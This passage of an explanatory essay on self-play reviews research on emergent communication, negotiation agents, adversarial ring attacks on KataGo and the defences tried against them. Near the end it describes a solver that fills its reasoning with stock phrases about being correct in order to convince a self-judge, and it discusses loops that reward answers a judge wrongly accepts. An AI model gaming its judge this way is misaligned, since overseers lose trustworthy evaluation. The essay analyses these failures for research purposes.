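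With ten objects and ten symbols, about 3.6 million codes (10!) work perfectly. If each training run picks one at random, a speaker from one run and a listener from another will agree on one object in ten on average, which is no better than guessing. Arbitrary codes have the same problem as the nine equal levers, but with many more options.

Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, looked for a cue that could help separately trained agents communicate. Their speakers were simulated bodies that sent messages by moving their joints. Movement used energy, and some messages were much more common than others. The most efficient code uses the lowest-energy gestures for the most common messages, so separate pairs could in principle arrive at the same code.

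In practice, pairs communicated almost perfectly with each other but poorly with unfamiliar partners. The researchers then trained an outside observer on many speakers, showing it only how much energy each gesture took. It identified new speakers' messages about 34% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common of the ten messages. Accuracy reached about 61% when speakers first practised low-energy movements and their own partners saw the whole gesture. Training may not reliably find a shared solution even when one exists.

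Other-play requires someone to list the interchangeable features in advance. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, found these features automatically in a simpler game. Their method compares agents from separate runs and searches for relabellings that turn one agent's strategy into another's. It then trains new agents with those labels shuffled, repeating the process until agents do as well with partners they have never trained with as with their own. The final agents performed as well as agents trained using other-play with a correct list.

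Some codes also stop working when the agents swap roles. Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, trained pairs in which one agent always spoke and the other always listened. On a task about shapes, the pairs were right 93% to 97% of the time in their usual roles and 20% to 21% of the time after swapping. The drop is unsurprising because neither agent had practised the other's role. When each agent also practised both roles alone, accuracy after swapping rose to between 96% and 99%.

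That high accuracy hid a difference between the agents, which still used the same word for different properties. The difference disappeared on the shapes task when an agent learned one role from a program with a fixed vocabulary and practised the other by playing with itself. The program gave the agent an outside source of meanings, which self-play then helped it carry over to the new role.

### Starting from English

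In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents that had already learned some English. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls, and each sees only their own values for the items. The researchers first trained a small network to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then used reinforcement learning to raise its score in negotiations with a copy.

When the researchers updated both negotiators, the language drifted away from human English, so they froze one copy and gave the other a round of imitation training after every four reinforcement-learning updates. This mostly worked. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each point in a human message, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

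The scores, which are out of 10 and count failed negotiations as zero, show that the agents still became specialised to their practice partner. The last agent also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message.

| Agent | Score against the frozen copy | Score against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
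| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With reinforcement learning and simulation | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The trained agents tended to repeat the same demand in different words. The frozen copy often gave in, while people walked away. When people agreed to a deal, the reinforcement-learning agent scored slightly higher than the imitation agent (6.4 against 6.2), so it had learned something useful about bargaining. But almost none of its improvement against the copy carried over to people. Its messages were still readable, so checking that the loop's language remained understandable would not have caught this problem.

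Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, found that training agents on human examples before self-play worked better than the reverse. Suppose self-play comes first, and the agents use A for red, B for green and C for blue. If human examples then teach them that A means green, they have two words for green and none for red. If they instead learn from the start that A means green, self-play gives them a reason to use B and C for the other two colours. They may still swap B and C, which only more human data could correct.

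On a harder task, in which agents described photographs in English, agents that alternated between human examples and self-play did much better than those that used human examples only at the start and finished with self-play. Self-play usually made their English worse, but the next set of human examples more than made up for it. Lowe and colleagues also trained 50 agents from different random starts and combined them into one, which worked better than training a single agent.

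These networks were tiny by current standards, and Lowe and colleagues didn't test models that had been trained on large bodies of text. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) tested a language model on the book-and-hat negotiations. The researchers changed the rewards to make some games cooperative and others competitive. They considered the results promising, but self-play made the dialogues less varied and didn't seem to teach negotiating tactics.

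### Blind spots in Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, almost every time. KataGo had this weakness even though Go programs don't have to coordinate with anyone and their training has a reliable outside check, since the rules settle every game correctly.

Researchers trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its response to a position but had no access to its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker then captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

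The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet human amateurs could beat the attacker, so it was winning by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo, not by playing strong Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the attacker's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

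Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two separately trained programs. Those rates are low, but an attacker that loses to amateurs should have almost no chance against superhuman programs. People who knew the trick also beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns adapting to each other for nine rounds. Another replaced KataGo's network, which processes local patterns on the board, with a vision transformer, which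 can compare distant points directly.

| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
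| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training. Every defence made attacks harder, and some attackers failed when the defended program searched further ahead. But each program still often lost to a new version of the ring attack. The variations look minor to people, who can defend against all of them about equally well. A program that had learned to stop one version often lost to another.

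The vision transformer is the most informative case. It trained only on its own games, so it shared neither weights nor training data with KataGo, and it used a different type of network. It still had the same weakness, so programs can share an error without having identical weights. People can easily learn to handle ring positions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the error. A second Go program trained in the same way would therefore have been a poor check on the first.

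Copies may still be part of the explanation, because each program learned by playing itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program is less likely to explore unusual positions when its opponent has identical strength and reasoning. If neither side ever attacks a ring, neither learns to defend one, and the problem doesn't show in the final score. The researchers didn't test this directly, and they also considered that the weakness might come from deep learning in general. Separating these explanations would require training an equally strong program against varied opponents and attacking it in the same way.

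### Leagues of opponents

AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, trained against a league of varied opponents, including older versions of itself and agents whose purpose was to find weaknesses in the current versions. In the Go example, such an agent would be rewarded for finding the ring attack, and the main program would then have to learn a defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that leagues may be more robust than plain self-play, although they take more compute to run. They didn't attack AlphaStar, so this remains a conjecture.

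The nine-round defence in Go worked somewhat like a small league and shows how hard it could be to find varied attacks. KataGo played about 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, and all the attackers in the sequence used some form of the ring attack. A league with several independent attackers might find more kinds of weakness. The same could apply to a language-model loop that rewards one copy for finding answers the judge wrongly accepts, but the loop would need an outside check to show that those answers were wrong.

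### How far the comparison goes for language models

Language models have already learned which words go with which meanings, so they have far fewer arbitrary choices to make than agents that invent a code. Pretraining also gives separate models many of the same preferences. In the one-word tests described earlier, 95% of answers to "Name a tree" were "oak". Two models drawn at random from that group would name the same tree at least 90% of the time (0.95²), without having trained together. These shared preferences reduce variety in a training loop, but they also make private conventions less likely.

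This protection is weaker where human language doesn't favour one option, as with the letters in the naming game. It can also wear off. The 2017 negotiators began with human English but lost it when both sides learned together. Larger models have seen far more text, and many training methods penalise drift from a reference copy, which works much like the negotiators' repeated imitation training. Neither safeguard prevents a model from learning tactics that work only on the partner it trains with.

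When language models do drift, they may be more likely to misuse familiar language than to invent a new one. In the long self-judged run described earlier, the solver filled its reasoning with stock phrases about being correct. A person could understand these phrases, and a separately trained judge might also find them convincing. Cross-play is a good test for private codes, but it can miss habits that exploit preferences most models share.

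The Go results don't depend on codes, so starting from human language offers less protection against that kind of failure. It may offer some, because human writing describes many mistakes and ways to exploit them, while KataGo learned Go mostly from its own games. But a proposer could still avoid a type of problem that its copy would get wrong, as the narrowing proposers in the earlier experiments might have done. Even a program or answer key that marks every answer correctly can't reveal that weakness if the proposer never poses such a problem.
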